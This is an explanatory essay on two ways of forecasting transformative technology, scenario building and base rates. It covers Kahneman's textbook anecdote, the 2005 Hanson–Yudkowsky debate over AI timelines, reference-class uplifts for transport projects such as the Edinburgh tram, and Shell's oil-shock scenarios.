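# Scenarios and Base Rates in Forecasting Transformative Technology

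## What are the two approaches, and how did futurists come to argue over them?

Forecasters who study very large technological changes mainly use two approaches. One is to write a scenario, an account of how events could unfold from the present, step by step, with causes. The other is to look up a base rate, which is the share of similar past cases in which an outcome occurred, or the spread of outcomes among them. The set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar is called the reference class. For example, to estimate when fusion power will reach the electricity grid, a forecaster can list the experiments, investments and permits that would have to come first and guess how long each will take, or check how long other power sources took to get from a first demonstration to commercial use. The two estimates may differ by decades. The dispute over which approach deserves more trust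 arises throughout forecasting, and artificial intelligence is its most contested recent case.

Psychologists have broader names for the two habits. A forecaster who reasons from the details of the case at hand takes the inside view, and scenario building is one form of it. The outside view treats the case as one member of a class and starts from that class's record. Reference-class forecasting, the most formal version of the outside view, takes the forecast directly from the distribution of outcomes in the class. Both terms have since acquired looser meanings. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, notes that people also use them to contrast private reasoning with reasoning that takes other people's opinions into account, or a first-person perspective with a third-person one.

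A transformative technology, in the strict sense, is one that would change the world about as much as the farming or industrial revolutions did. Very few changes have been that large, so it is hard to estimate a base rate by counting past cases.

### The curriculum committee

The distinction between the two views came from a school textbook project that fell far behind schedule. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making. To design it, he assembled a team of several experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had written a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters and had taught a few trial lessons. Kahneman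 then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months.

Kahneman then asked Fox to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing, and to say how much longer they had needed from the same stage. After a long silence, Fox said that about 40 percent of them had given up. Of the teams that finished, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked how their own team compared in skill and resources, and Fox rated it slightly below average. Fox had known this record when he gave his own estimate a few minutes earlier, but he had not connected it with the forecast, and his estimate was well within the group's range.

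The team talked it over for a few minutes and carried on as before. The textbook took eight years. Kahneman had left the team and the country by then, the ministry had lost interest, and no one ever used it.

Kahneman published the story at least twice, first in a 1993 paper and later in a book. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reproduces the passage from the paper, and *Beware the ‘inside view’* is an excerpt from the book. Both versions give the same figures, but the 1993 text later describes Fox's statistics as implying "an even chance of failure", which is higher than the 40 percent he gave.

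In his later account, Kahneman blames extrapolation for how far off the estimates were. The team knew how long two chapters had taken and how many remained, but the early chapters were the easy ones, and enthusiasm was probably at its peak when the team wrote them. Divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems then delayed the work. Nobody could have planned for those particular misfortunes, since each was unlikely, but the chance that something will go wrong in a long project is high. The time earlier teams had taken already included the delays from their own misfortunes, so Fox could use their record without knowing what had gone wrong.

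The record supplies what Kahneman calls a baseline prediction, the prediction a forecaster would make about a case knowing only its category. The forecaster then adjusts it for the details of the case. In Kahneman's example, someone guessing the height of a woman who lives in New York City starts from the average for women in the city. They adjust upward on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. For the textbook, Fox's rating of "slightly below average" called for a forecast a little worse than the record.

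The story is memorable but rather weak evidence. The data came from one man's recollection of a handful of teams, and one finished textbook can't test a predicted range of outcomes. Kahneman concedes that the accuracy of Fox's forecast was "surely a fluke" and that the case for the outside view has to rest on general grounds.

### The claim of 1993

Kahneman and Lovallo gave those grounds in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), a paper on how businesses handle risk. They argue that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. They also argue that when people apply both methods "with equal intelligence and skill", the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate. Because this claim assumes equal skill, it does not imply that a carelessly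 chosen average will beat an expert. They introduced the comparison with the words "It should be obvious", presenting it as an argument rather than a measurement.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later argued in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) that forecasters who take the outside view do not have to make scenarios, imagine events or judge their own abilities, "so they cannot get all these things wrong". They can still choose the wrong reference class. He also cites an experiment in which students entering a college expected, on average, to do better than 84 percent of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average rating was 20 percent lower, though still overconfident. The students had already known the scores, much as Fox had known about the other teams.

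Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find when a project involves new and unfamiliar technologies, and that a forecast built on precedent may miss outcomes that lie beyond all precedent. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) repeats the second point but limits it to "very few instances". That seems fair for railways and bridges. But a transformative technology is unfamiliar by definition, and its effects would have two or three precedents at most, so these exceptions cover nearly all of what a futurist studies.

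### The mailing list, October 2005

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, raised the matter with futurists on 11 October 2005, when he sent *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists centered on the Extropy Institute. He had not found the 1993 paper online, so he worked from a 2002 review in which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers summarized it. They warned that people who take the inside view often get caught up in scenario thinking, which makes it too easy to win support for "far-out predictions". Hanson asked whether we overestimate technical change because we imagine the particular process that would produce an innovation, instead of looking at how long similar innovations have taken.

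This was a bigger step than it looked, because Kahneman's committee had been forecasting its own work. Futurists who predict when someone else will invent something may have hopes too, but they have no deadline of their own to miss, so they may not err in the same direction or by as much. Hanson offered the idea as a question, without data on past innovations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, rejected the premise that night. He wrote that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view of when it would arrive, and that anyone who tried to put a number on the date was "just... plain... screwed". He argued that the method requires data that are nearly independent and identically distributed, meaning repeated draws from one unchanging source, and that analogies to the past fall short of this. He added that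 people tend to pick such analogies after deciding what the answer ought to be.

Hanson replied that the paper set no such requirement, and he proposed a class for the hard case, made up of all predictions of events that the predictor said were unlike anything else. He suggested counting the fraction that came true and noting how long each took. Even a forecaster who knew nothing else about an event would then have a rough probability and waiting time. The forecaster could also put other characteristics of the predictions into a multiple regression, which estimates the influence of several factors at once.

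"This is exactly what I think you can't do," Yudkowsky answered the next day. He argued that the class of curriculum projects had worked because it was obvious and nobody had to invent it, whereas Hanson had invented his class after the question came up, when he could already guess what sort of data he would find. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson had not used the class of predictions about technology, or of predictions by people whose names end in N. He also objected that no existing source listed the members of Hanson's class. Someone would have to decide what belonged, and would probably remember the famous failures or the famous successes, depending on their thesis. Yudkowsky declined to say what makes a class obvious, because he thought a list of criteria would only give people more items to bend. For him, taking a real outside view meant opening a statistical paper or asking an expert what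 happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing.

Hanson defended his position that afternoon by quoting Kahneman and Lovallo's own warning that people treat important decisions as unique even when useful information about other cases is available. He argued that one can do statistics on any dataset, and that the result is biased only if one excludes cases because of the direction in which they push it. His main argument was that inside-view forecasts fail so often that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement". He cited the finding that simple linear models, which add up a few weighted factors, often beat sophisticated human intuition.

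Yudkowsky makes the curriculum case sound simpler than it was. A room full of people with professional expertise in forecasting had met for a year without thinking of the class that may now look obvious. Fox also drew his cases from memory, so the selective recall that Yudkowsky feared could have affected them as well. Yudkowsky's main point was stronger. Fox's teams had all tried to do the same thing, and the classic successes of linear models come from similar settings, where people make repeated judgments about students or patients and have plenty of recorded outcomes to check against. Those successes are a good reason to trust crude formulas, but they provide little evidence about a crude *class* when people disagree over what belongs in it. Hanson himself had moved within a day from the time that similar innovations took to the fate of predictions about unprecedented events, and the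 two could easily give different answers. Later disputes over the choice of class arose from the same problem.

### Three positions

The thread settled nothing. Max More, the chairman of the Extropy Institute, contributed commentaries he had written for a business audience. In them he recommended reference-class forecasting together with a "premortem", in which planners suppose that their project has failed and work out why. He also saw some use for scenario planning.

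A month later the list was discussing a draft of the Proactionary Principle, a statement meant to rival the precautionary principle in technology policy. On 8 November the cryptographer Hal Finney recalled the October debate in that thread, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). He noticed that some of the draft's advice amounted to inside-view forecasting, because it recommended setting up scenarios, looking at the probable outcomes and deciding on that basis. The paper they had all been discussing showed that this method was prone to many cognitive biases, but Finney wasn't sure there was a better one. He suggested that perhaps forecasters should study how earlier upheavals of comparable force played out, but that every big innovation might be too new for them to learn much from history. "I didn't see a consensus appear," he wrote. He wanted research into how well the various methods perform,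 including traditional scenarios.

Yudkowsky replied within two hours, agreeing with Finney's account of scenario forecasting and adding another bias, which he called defensibility. People analyse risks partly to calm their anxiety or to escape blame if things go wrong, he wrote. Anyone can complete an analysis by putting numbers on their ignorance, but avoiding the catastrophe may be far harder.

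The draft principle relied on scenarios, while Hanson wanted to start from a class of past cases, even a rough one. Yudkowsky's October and November messages together put him in a third position, that neither method can be used to predict when AI will arrive, although the November message does not mention dates.

### Causal models and trends

Yudkowsky still made forecasts. In a later essay, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he said he preferred to fall back on causal reasoning "in order to make weak, vague predictions". His example, which had a direction and a mechanism but no date, was that some AI will eventually improve itself in a local runaway, rather than an acceleration spread across the whole economy.

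Causal models belong mostly to the inside view, because the modeller reasons from how the thing works, but they can also include base rates. Someone modelling the spread of electric cars might reason from battery costs to prices and from prices to sales, then use a base rate, the speed at which buyers took up earlier household technologies, to estimate how quickly they will switch to electric cars.

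Trend extrapolation, which continues a measured series into the future, is harder to classify. Tetlock and Mellers listed it with scenarios under the inside view, and Kahneman's team did a rough version of it when it projected from two chapters to a whole book. Other people call it an outside view because it relies on past data and doesn't require an explanation of the mechanism. But a trend uses the history of one series, not a class of cases. A forecaster who extends forty years of falling solar prices by another ten has forty data points but only one case. To make a reference-class forecast, she would have to gather many series that had run as steadily for as long and count how many continued for ten more years.

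In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson agreed that the two views form a continuum. Near the outside end, forecasters make short inferences from surface features whose value is widely known. Towards the inside end, they use concepts about internal workings and longer chains of inference. Completion times for curricula lie near the outside end, a detailed scenario lies near the inside end, and most trends and causal models fall somewhere between. Hanson thought the key issue was how well grounded the forecaster's abstractions are. Yudkowsky doubted that this could settle an argument, since each side can say that its own abstractions are better grounded. He proposed listing the underlying events without their labels and asking how much they reveal about the event being forecast. He thought the step from the invention of agriculture to self-improving AI looked pretty weak by that test.

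## How is a forecast made from base rates?

Kahneman's committee had two very different forecasts for the same textbook, its own and the one from Fox's record, and no rule for combining them. Kahneman and his close collaborator, the psychologist Amos Tversky, proposed one in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency that they republished in a volume on forecasting in 1979. The report describes five steps that an analyst can work through with an expert.

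### The five steps

Their main example is a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel. He knows something about this book, such as its author, style and plot, and about how novels sell in general. Under the procedure, he writes down both and then decides how much weight each deserves.

Someone forecasting a new book's sales begins by choosing a reference class, which could be other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels. The widest class, all hardcover novels, gives the best estimate of how sales are distributed, but its members may have little in common with the new book. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there may be few of them, and the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky thought that books on the same topic might be the best compromise. When past cases look too different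 to compare, changing the units can help. The development costs of a new aircraft and a new drug have little in common, but the percentages by which the two projects went over budget can be compared, because both depend partly on how realistic the planners were.

The second step is to find the distribution of outcomes in the class. The publisher may have sales records. If not, the analyst asks him for the average and a few other points in the distribution, such as the share of these books that sell more than 15,000 copies.

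Next, the editor makes an intuitive estimate from what he knows about this particular book. Kahneman and Tversky expected him to match the estimate to his impression of the manuscript. If only one in twenty recent manuscripts impressed him more, he will probably predict sales in the top 5 percent. Because an editor's impressions don't predict sales perfectly, he shouldn't match the two this way.

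The fourth step is therefore to judge how predictable such cases are, measured by r, the correlation between estimates of this kind and the outcomes. It is 0 if the estimates carry no information and 1 if they track the outcomes perfectly. The analyst can calculate r from old forecasts if someone kept them. Otherwise, the analyst can ask how often the publisher would correctly pick which of two manuscripts will sell more. If the share of correct picks is p, then 2p − 1 is a rough substitute for r. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time gets 0.6, and someone who is right half the time, as expected by chance, gets 0. Experts may well overestimate predictability, because past outcomes look more predictable in hindsight and because people remember when their strong first impressions proved correct.

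The last step moves the estimate toward the class mean:

forecast = class mean + r × (intuitive estimate − class mean)

If the publisher expects 12,000 copies, the class averages 4,000 and r is 0.6, the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If r is 0, the publisher should predict the class average for every book, however much he likes it.

The same calculation works for a project. Suppose that similar projects took 8 years on average, the team expects to need 2, and r is 0.3. The forecast is 8 + 0.3 × (2 − 8) = 6.2 years. The team's estimate lowers the forecast by 1.8 years from the class mean, rather than by the full 6.

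Apart from r, which is made up, those figures are close to the textbook committee's, and the textbook took eight years. The formula's forecast is too low because it corrects estimates that are too extreme but assumes they are right on average, which planners' estimates usually aren't. If every curriculum team initially guesses about two years, a forecaster learns nothing about this team from the same guess, and the best forecast is the mean of eight years. That mean covers only the teams that finished, so the forecaster also has to state the chance of never finishing.

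Kahneman and Tversky corrected the range around a forecast as well as the forecast itself. When people give a range that they are 98 percent sure contains the answer, the answer should fall outside it 2 percent of the time. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky cite, it typically did so more than 25 percent of the time. They suggested starting from the range for the whole class and multiplying its width by √(1 − r²). If a forecaster has only a little skill at telling cases apart, such as r = 0.3, the range for the single case is still about 95 percent as wide as the range for the class.

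They also anticipated the objection that forecasts pulled toward the average will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They agreed, but answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional. That is a good answer for a publisher with a hundred titles a year, but it is less convincing when missing one exceptional case would do more harm than a great many false alarms. They offered the procedure as a set of suggestions and said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

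### Uplifts for large projects

Flyvbjerg adapted the idea for roads, railways and bridges, with three steps instead of five. The planner picks a class of finished projects, finds how far each one overran its estimated cost, and adds a percentage, called an uplift, to the new project's estimate. Because the distribution consists of overruns, it reflects the optimism that planners share, which the correction formula misses. This version does not use r and keeps the engineers' estimate at full weight, so whatever they know about the site or the design still counts.

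The size of the uplift depends on how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi compiled reference classes for the UK Department for Transport, including one of 46 rail projects. Half of the rail projects overran by 40 percent or less, after inflation, so a funder who accepts a 50 percent risk of going over budget adds 40 percent to the estimate. Four-fifths overran by 57 percent or less, so a funder who accepts a 20 percent risk adds 57 percent. A 10 percent risk requires an uplift of 68 percent. A government that pays for many projects at once can accept the 50 percent risk, since savings on some will offset overruns on others. For large local schemes, the department usually wanted a risk of 20 percent. A budget set that way includes a safety margin, so the project will probably cost less.

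Planners first used these uplifts in October 2004, on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25 percent, to allow for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. A committee of the Scottish Parliament hired the engineering firm Ove Arup to check the case. Arup multiplied the base cost by 1.4 to get £357 million, the budget with an even chance of being enough, and by 1.57 to get £400 million, which had an 80 percent chance. It added that both figures were probably low, because the uplifts were meant for projects ready for a decision to build and the tram was at an earlier stage. Arup concluded that the promoter's estimate was optimistic. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, the forecast led to a re-evaluation of the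 tram.

Edinburgh eventually built a tram, though not the Line 2 of 2004, and its cost led to a public inquiry. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) traces how the planners set the allowance for risk. In 2005 they classed the tram as standard civil engineering, a category for which their source study had data from just three projects, all roads, and set the allowance at 24 percent. In 2006 they cut it to 12 percent and dropped the separate uplift for optimism. The final business case of 2007 used 15 percent, which the planners said gave 90 percent certainty. Based on the reference class of rail projects, that certainty required an allowance of 68 percent. The tram overran by 52 percent in real terms, which falls between the allowances for 50 and 80 percent certainty in that class.

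Flyvbjerg was judging the neglect of his own method, but he and Budzier found the planners' approach broadly similar to that of other projects at the time. Official guidance allowed planners to reduce the uplift as they identified particular risks. The Edinburgh team argued that its contracts would pass many of those risks to the builders, but nobody had tested that claim when the team relied on it. Any adjustment for the details of a case can reintroduce the original optimism, so Flyvbjerg and Budzier want objective evidence before anyone lowers an uplift.

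The uplifts turned out to be less reliable than they looked. In 2020 the department published *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, by Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that now holds Flyvbjerg's database. The update used several times as many projects as the original.

| Type of project | Projects in 2004 | 50% level | 80% level | Projects in 2020 | 50% level | 80% level |
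|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

The typical rail overrun fell by half, while the 80 percent level hardly changed. With the later figures, Arup's even-odds budget for Line 2 would have been about £303 million, less than the promoter was asking for, and its 80 percent budget would have been £408 million. The larger class therefore still supports the advice to keep a large reserve, but it is no longer enough on its own to show that the line would most likely cost more than £320 million. That claim would have to rest on Arup's other point, that the plans were at an early stage. The original class had 46 projects, more than the 20 to 30 that Flyvbjerg and Budzier consider enough to get started.

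### How well has it worked on projects?

Most tests of the method compare what a reference class would have predicted for finished projects with what happened. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared the method with two standard techniques. One was Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer simulates the project many times with randomly varied costs and durations. The other was earned value management, which projects the final cost and date from the work done and money spent so far. Reference-class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

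*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers on the method, reports that the 2016 comparison used data from only one construction project. Batselier and Vanhoucke tested four reference classes on that project, ranging from construction projects in general to office finishing works, and judged the forecasts on accuracy, stability and timeliness. The method won on all three, which is encouraging, but one project isn't enough to tell how often it would win.

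Vanhoucke later took part in a larger test with Servranckx and Aouam, described in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*. They interviewed 76 project managers, mostly to learn which properties make two projects similar, and then tried the best six properties on 52 real projects. In their preliminary results, the method improved forecasts by an average of 4.30 percentage points for time and 2.58 for cost. Classes that matched on more properties did better, even though they contained fewer projects. Matching on one property improved time forecasts by 2.24 points and matching on five improved them by 6.89, with a slight drop at six. The researchers also tried a version of the uplift that accounted for the spread of past errors, but it made forecasts worse than the managers' originals, by 6.36 points for time and 4.06 for cost. They suspect that it made the forecasts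 too pessimistic, which can happen when an uplift large enough to protect a budget is applied to a best guess.

The other studies in the review mostly favor the method. Bayram and Al-Jibouri studied 420 Turkish building projects and found it the most accurate option early in a project, but statistical models that used details of the finished design did better later. Fridgeirsson saw no clear reason to adopt it for transport projects in Iceland, possibly because the existing forecasts there were fairly accurate. The method seems to help most when planners know little about the project and their usual estimates are badly off. An informal version can also help. In *Relative performance of judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, 55 people with some expertise forecast more accurately when they recalled similar past projects than when they relied on unaided judgment, and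 more accurately still when they pooled their examples in groups.

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) points out a weakness in backward-looking tests. They cover only projects that someone had already approved, funded and finished, and nobody's funding depended on the forecast. Park instead used 107 major projects to study what happened after the UK made the method mandatory in 2003. The average overrun fell from 38 percent to 5 percent. The share of British projects that stayed within budget was also 12 percent above the official target, while the share in the United States, which had not adopted the method, was 17 percent below.

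This is the best evidence that the method works in practice, but it has gaps. The government had discarded the records of the older projects, so Park took the 38 percent from an earlier Treasury study of large public procurement and compared it with newly collected data on 39 large British projects. The two groups may have differed in other ways. The American comparison helps to rule out changes that affected both countries, such as better construction techniques, but not other British reforms of the same period. Adding an uplift also makes a budget harder to exceed, so the smaller overruns are what better forecasts should produce, but they don't show that projects became cheaper to build.

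Cantarelli and colleagues describe work by Peter Love and others who reject the explanation behind the method. These researchers attribute overruns to complexity and uncertainty more than to bias, and note that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. If they are right, an uplift can still correct the average error, but it would correct individual projects less well because some would need no uplift. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* disputes the finding that reference class forecasting has led to accurate cost estimates. Oxford Global Projects, which has good reason to favor the method, concludes that it beats the alternatives only when the past projects are similar, the projects are large enough and the class contains enough of them.

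### From a yearly rate to a long-run probability

Many forecasts concern whether something will happen by a certain date, and for these the base rate is often a yearly frequency. If a certain type of dam has failed once in every hundred years of operation, counting all such dams together, the rate is 1 percent a year. Turning this into a probability for a longer period takes one formula. With a yearly probability f, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − f. The chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − f) multiplied by itself T times, so the chance that the event happens at least once is

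1 − (1 − f)^T

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses nuclear war to illustrate how a forecast is made from a base rate. Purely as an example, it assumes a risk of 1 percent a year. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6 percent, which leaves a 63.4 percent chance of at least one war.

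People tend to underestimate how fast a small annual risk builds up. Given a risk of 1 percent a year, some in effect average the years and give 1 percent for the whole century. Others add the years together and get 100 percent, when the correct figure is about 63 percent. Adding is nearly right over short periods, since the risk over ten years is 9.6 percent and adding gives 10. The calculation also works in reverse. An even chance of an event within 50 years implies a rate of about 1.4 percent a year, which can be compared with how often similar events have happened.

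The 63.4 percent figure is correct only if the risk is the same every year and each year is independent of the others. A changing risk is easy to handle: multiply together each year's chance of the event not happening, then subtract the result from 1. If the risk drops from 1 percent to half a percent after 50 years, the century's total is 53 percent. Uncertainty about the rate is harder to handle. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or zero. Her average is still 1 percent, but her probability for the century should be only 43 percent, because in half of the possibilities the event never happens. Each year without the event should also make her think the lower rate more likely. An event with no precedent has no observed rate to put into the formula, so the forecaster needs another source for her prior, the probability she assigns before considering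 the evidence particular to the case.

### What the past cases have to be like

These calculations all need many completed cases that arose from much the same process as the new one. A small class can give the wrong answer, as the rail figures showed. The cases must be complete because a project still under construction has no final cost, and this makes reference classes old. The newest rail project in the 2020 class dates from 2011, so a planner who uses that class has to assume that rail projects still go wrong in much the same way. That assumption is fairly safe for transport, since Flyvbjerg found no improvement in the accuracy of cost forecasts over 70 years. Even a large class of similar cases can mislead if a few extreme outcomes dominate it, or if planners lower their estimates because they expect an uplift.

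Weather forecasters come close to the ideal. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which forecasters gave ranges for the next day's temperature, and the ranges contained the actual temperature about as often as the forecasters claimed. The forecasters had seen the same patterns many times and learned the result each time.

Questions at the other end have little or no record of similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky thought that reframing could give some of these a usable base rate. To predict England's share of the world market for a new kind of urban transport in 2000, an expert could start from the country's share in a range of existing technologies, adjust for the long-term trend in its trade, and then ask how transport would compare. They considered other questions essentially unique, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia. For those,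 they wrote, the expert has to rely entirely on information about the case itself.

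## How is a scenario built, and what is it supposed to do?

Scenario writing developed as a way to study events of the kind that Kahneman and Tversky would later call essentially unique. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied how a nuclear war might begin. He had no past cases to count, so he wrote step-by-step accounts of crises that could lead to nuclear war, looking for the points where a decision might change the outcome. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, where he turned to the economy and technology of the coming decades.

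### Shell and the oil shock

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous. Its 1965 planning system looked six years ahead and was based on the assumption that existing trends would continue. Then an internal study looking ahead to the year 2000 found that the company could not keep expanding as it had, and that power in the oil market would shift from buyers to sellers. Shell asked a dozen of its businesses to try looking 15 years ahead. Pierre Wack, a planner at the French subsidiary who knew Kahn's work, described what followed in *Scenarios* (1985).

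The French team picked two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, and combined them into four scenarios. Wack found that these led only to obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. In 1971 Shell's planners wrote four scenarios for the whole company, including one in which the producing countries tripled their tax on oil and one in which economic growth halved. Top managers couldn't use these either. They were used to judging risks in oil exploration, where they had geological theory and comparable sites to guide them, but the scenarios gave them no such guidance.

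The planners then studied the oil-producing countries one at a time. Iran's reserves would start to shrink in the second half of the 1970s, so Iran would gain more by raising prices than by pumping faster. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it a reason to leave oil in the ground. Meanwhile, the United States, Europe and Japan needed more imports every year. Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for consequences like these, which follow from things that have already happened. He explained that when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone can tell that something extraordinary will happen in the cities downstream within days.

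In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios in two families. In the first family, an oil shortage began in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation, and the three versions differed in how consuming countries responded. In the second family the oil kept flowing, and the planners included it largely to show managers how much would have to go right. One version required three "miracles": explorers would find enough new oil in every region at once, producers would run down their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident would create a need for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 percent chance of yielding enough oil. If the regions were independent, the chance that even three of them would all yield enough was under 3 percent.

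In response, Shell's management extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies, and warned the governments of the main consuming countries. But over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centers were acting on the scenarios. For the 1973 edition, the planners dropped the second family and treated the disruption as certain, with only its date and size in doubt. They told exploration managers to expect to lose most of their concessions, and refiners to expect slow growth. They also worked out how much Shell would regret its preparations if the shock came 5 or 15 years late. That October, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and within months oil prices had roughly quadrupled. Wack wrote that Shell had decentralized its decisions further and could therefore adjust faster.

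Later accounts disagree about how much the scenarios achieved. The business magazine strategy+business credits them with warning Shell's directors of the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse of the oil market and the fall of the Soviet Union. In *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2025), Schoemaker and Phadnis write that the company ignored its first scenarios because a small group of planners in London had produced them without involving enough senior leaders. They add that Shell did not foresee the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. "Ignored" is harsher than Wack's estimate of a third, but Wack also says that only the events of October convinced the remaining doubters. *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), a historical study, proposes a less neutral motive for the scenarios, which is that multinationals needed to think ahead to protect their interests as global capitalism changed,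 and oil companies also had to manage what the public expected of them.

Wack is the main source for a success he helped bring about, and nobody can know what Shell would have done without him. The success also looks more like a forecast than the legend suggests. By 1973 the planners had dropped their alternatives and, in Wack's words, "knew it would happen". They had used a causal model based on the interests of the producing countries, and their 1972 estimate of the date was about two years too late. The episode is therefore better evidence for a careful inside view than for writing several scenarios.

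### The usual procedure

Most planners now use some version of a procedure that the futurist Peter Schwartz popularized in a 1991 book. *Scenario planning*, a post on LessWrong, summarizes the procedure. Suppose an electricity company has to decide whether to build a large gas-fired power station that would run for 40 years, and fusion power might become cheap in that time.

The first step, as in The Uncertainty Project's *Scenario Planning*, is to clarify the decision. The planners can then work out how far ahead to look and what to leave out. The company needs to know about electricity prices over 40 years, but not about the future of air travel.

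Next, the planners list the driving forces that could affect the decision, usually under social, technological, environmental, economic and political headings. They separate the predetermined elements, such as when the company's old power stations will wear out, from the critical uncertainties, such as what fusion will cost.

Planners then rank the forces by impact and uncertainty. They include forces with large, predictable effects in every scenario and drop those with little effect. McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning* recommends ranking the forces qualitatively at first, because early attempts to quantify the uncertainties tend to cause paralysis or false precision.

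The two forces that rank highest on both counts become the axes of a grid. For the electricity company, these might be whether cheap fusion arrives early or late and whether demand grows fast or slowly. The planners name each of the four corners and write a story that explains how the world got there from today. The stories often share an opening, since people can usually forecast the very near future roughly, and the planners have to choose where the stories diverge.

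For each story, the planners also choose early signals that events are heading that way, such as an ordinary utility ordering a commercial fusion plant. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe how the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, organized this monitoring. Every quarter, 15 experts cut a list of about 100 signals to the 20 or 30 most relevant. Through this process, the agency noticed a slowdown in the commercial use of radio tags early enough to adjust its plans. Signals that fit none of the stories can be the most useful, because they suggest that the stories need revising.

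Finally, the planners test the current plan against every scenario. The large power station might pay only if fusion came late and demand grew fast, while several small units, built one at a time, might do fairly well in all four scenarios. Around 2011, a chemical company that Schoemaker and Phadnis call Alchemy tested its supply chain for Asia and the Pacific in this way. By mid-2014 the projects that suited most of its four scenarios were going smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one.

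Wack noticed a weakness in the grid before it became standard. His French exercise of 1970 crossed two uncertainties to make four stories, and he thought such combinations of "obvious uncertainties" did little to help decision-makers. Shell benefited instead from studying the producers, which the usual procedure allows for but does not guarantee. Planners can also choose axes that keep all four stories close to the present. The blog post *CIA futures report misses discontinuity* (2005) made this complaint about the US National Intelligence Council's four scenarios for 2020, which were mostly about the issues of 2004. It expressed doubt, for example, that Iran and North Korea would still be the main countries at odds with the West. Both were still adversaries of the United States in 2020, so staying close to the present is not always a mistake.

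### One story, year by year

Forward chaining is a different way to write a scenario. The writer describes the most plausible next year, treats it as settled, and then describes the year that would most plausibly follow. Daniel Kokotajlo used this method to write *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), a story about AI.

In the grid method, planners fix the four endings first and then explain how each could come about. In forward chaining, the writer doesn't choose the ending, which makes gaps easier to spot. Someone who wants fusion to supply half of a country's electricity in year twelve has to say in year eight who is building the plants and who is lending the money. The drawback is that every choice excludes the alternatives. Even the most plausible complete scenario is unlikely to come true in all its parts, and if the writer gets year two wrong, the later years depend on something that didn't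 happen and the reader has no other scenario to use.

### Prediction and preparation

A scenario can be a prediction of what will happen or a way to prepare for what could. A forward-chained story is usually closer to a prediction, because the writer presents it as the most likely course of events. Readers can test it by comparing its claims with what happened and scoring any probabilities the writer attached.

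The four stories in a grid serve a different purpose from most forecasts. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that each story may have a low probability, whereas most forecasts are meant to describe a likely outcome. In *Scenarios, strategy and strategy process*, Kees van der Heijden, who also worked on scenarios at Shell, argues that when further effort to work out what will happen brings little return, planners should ask "What do we do if...?" instead. A 2013 Harvard Business Review article likewise maintains that Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future.

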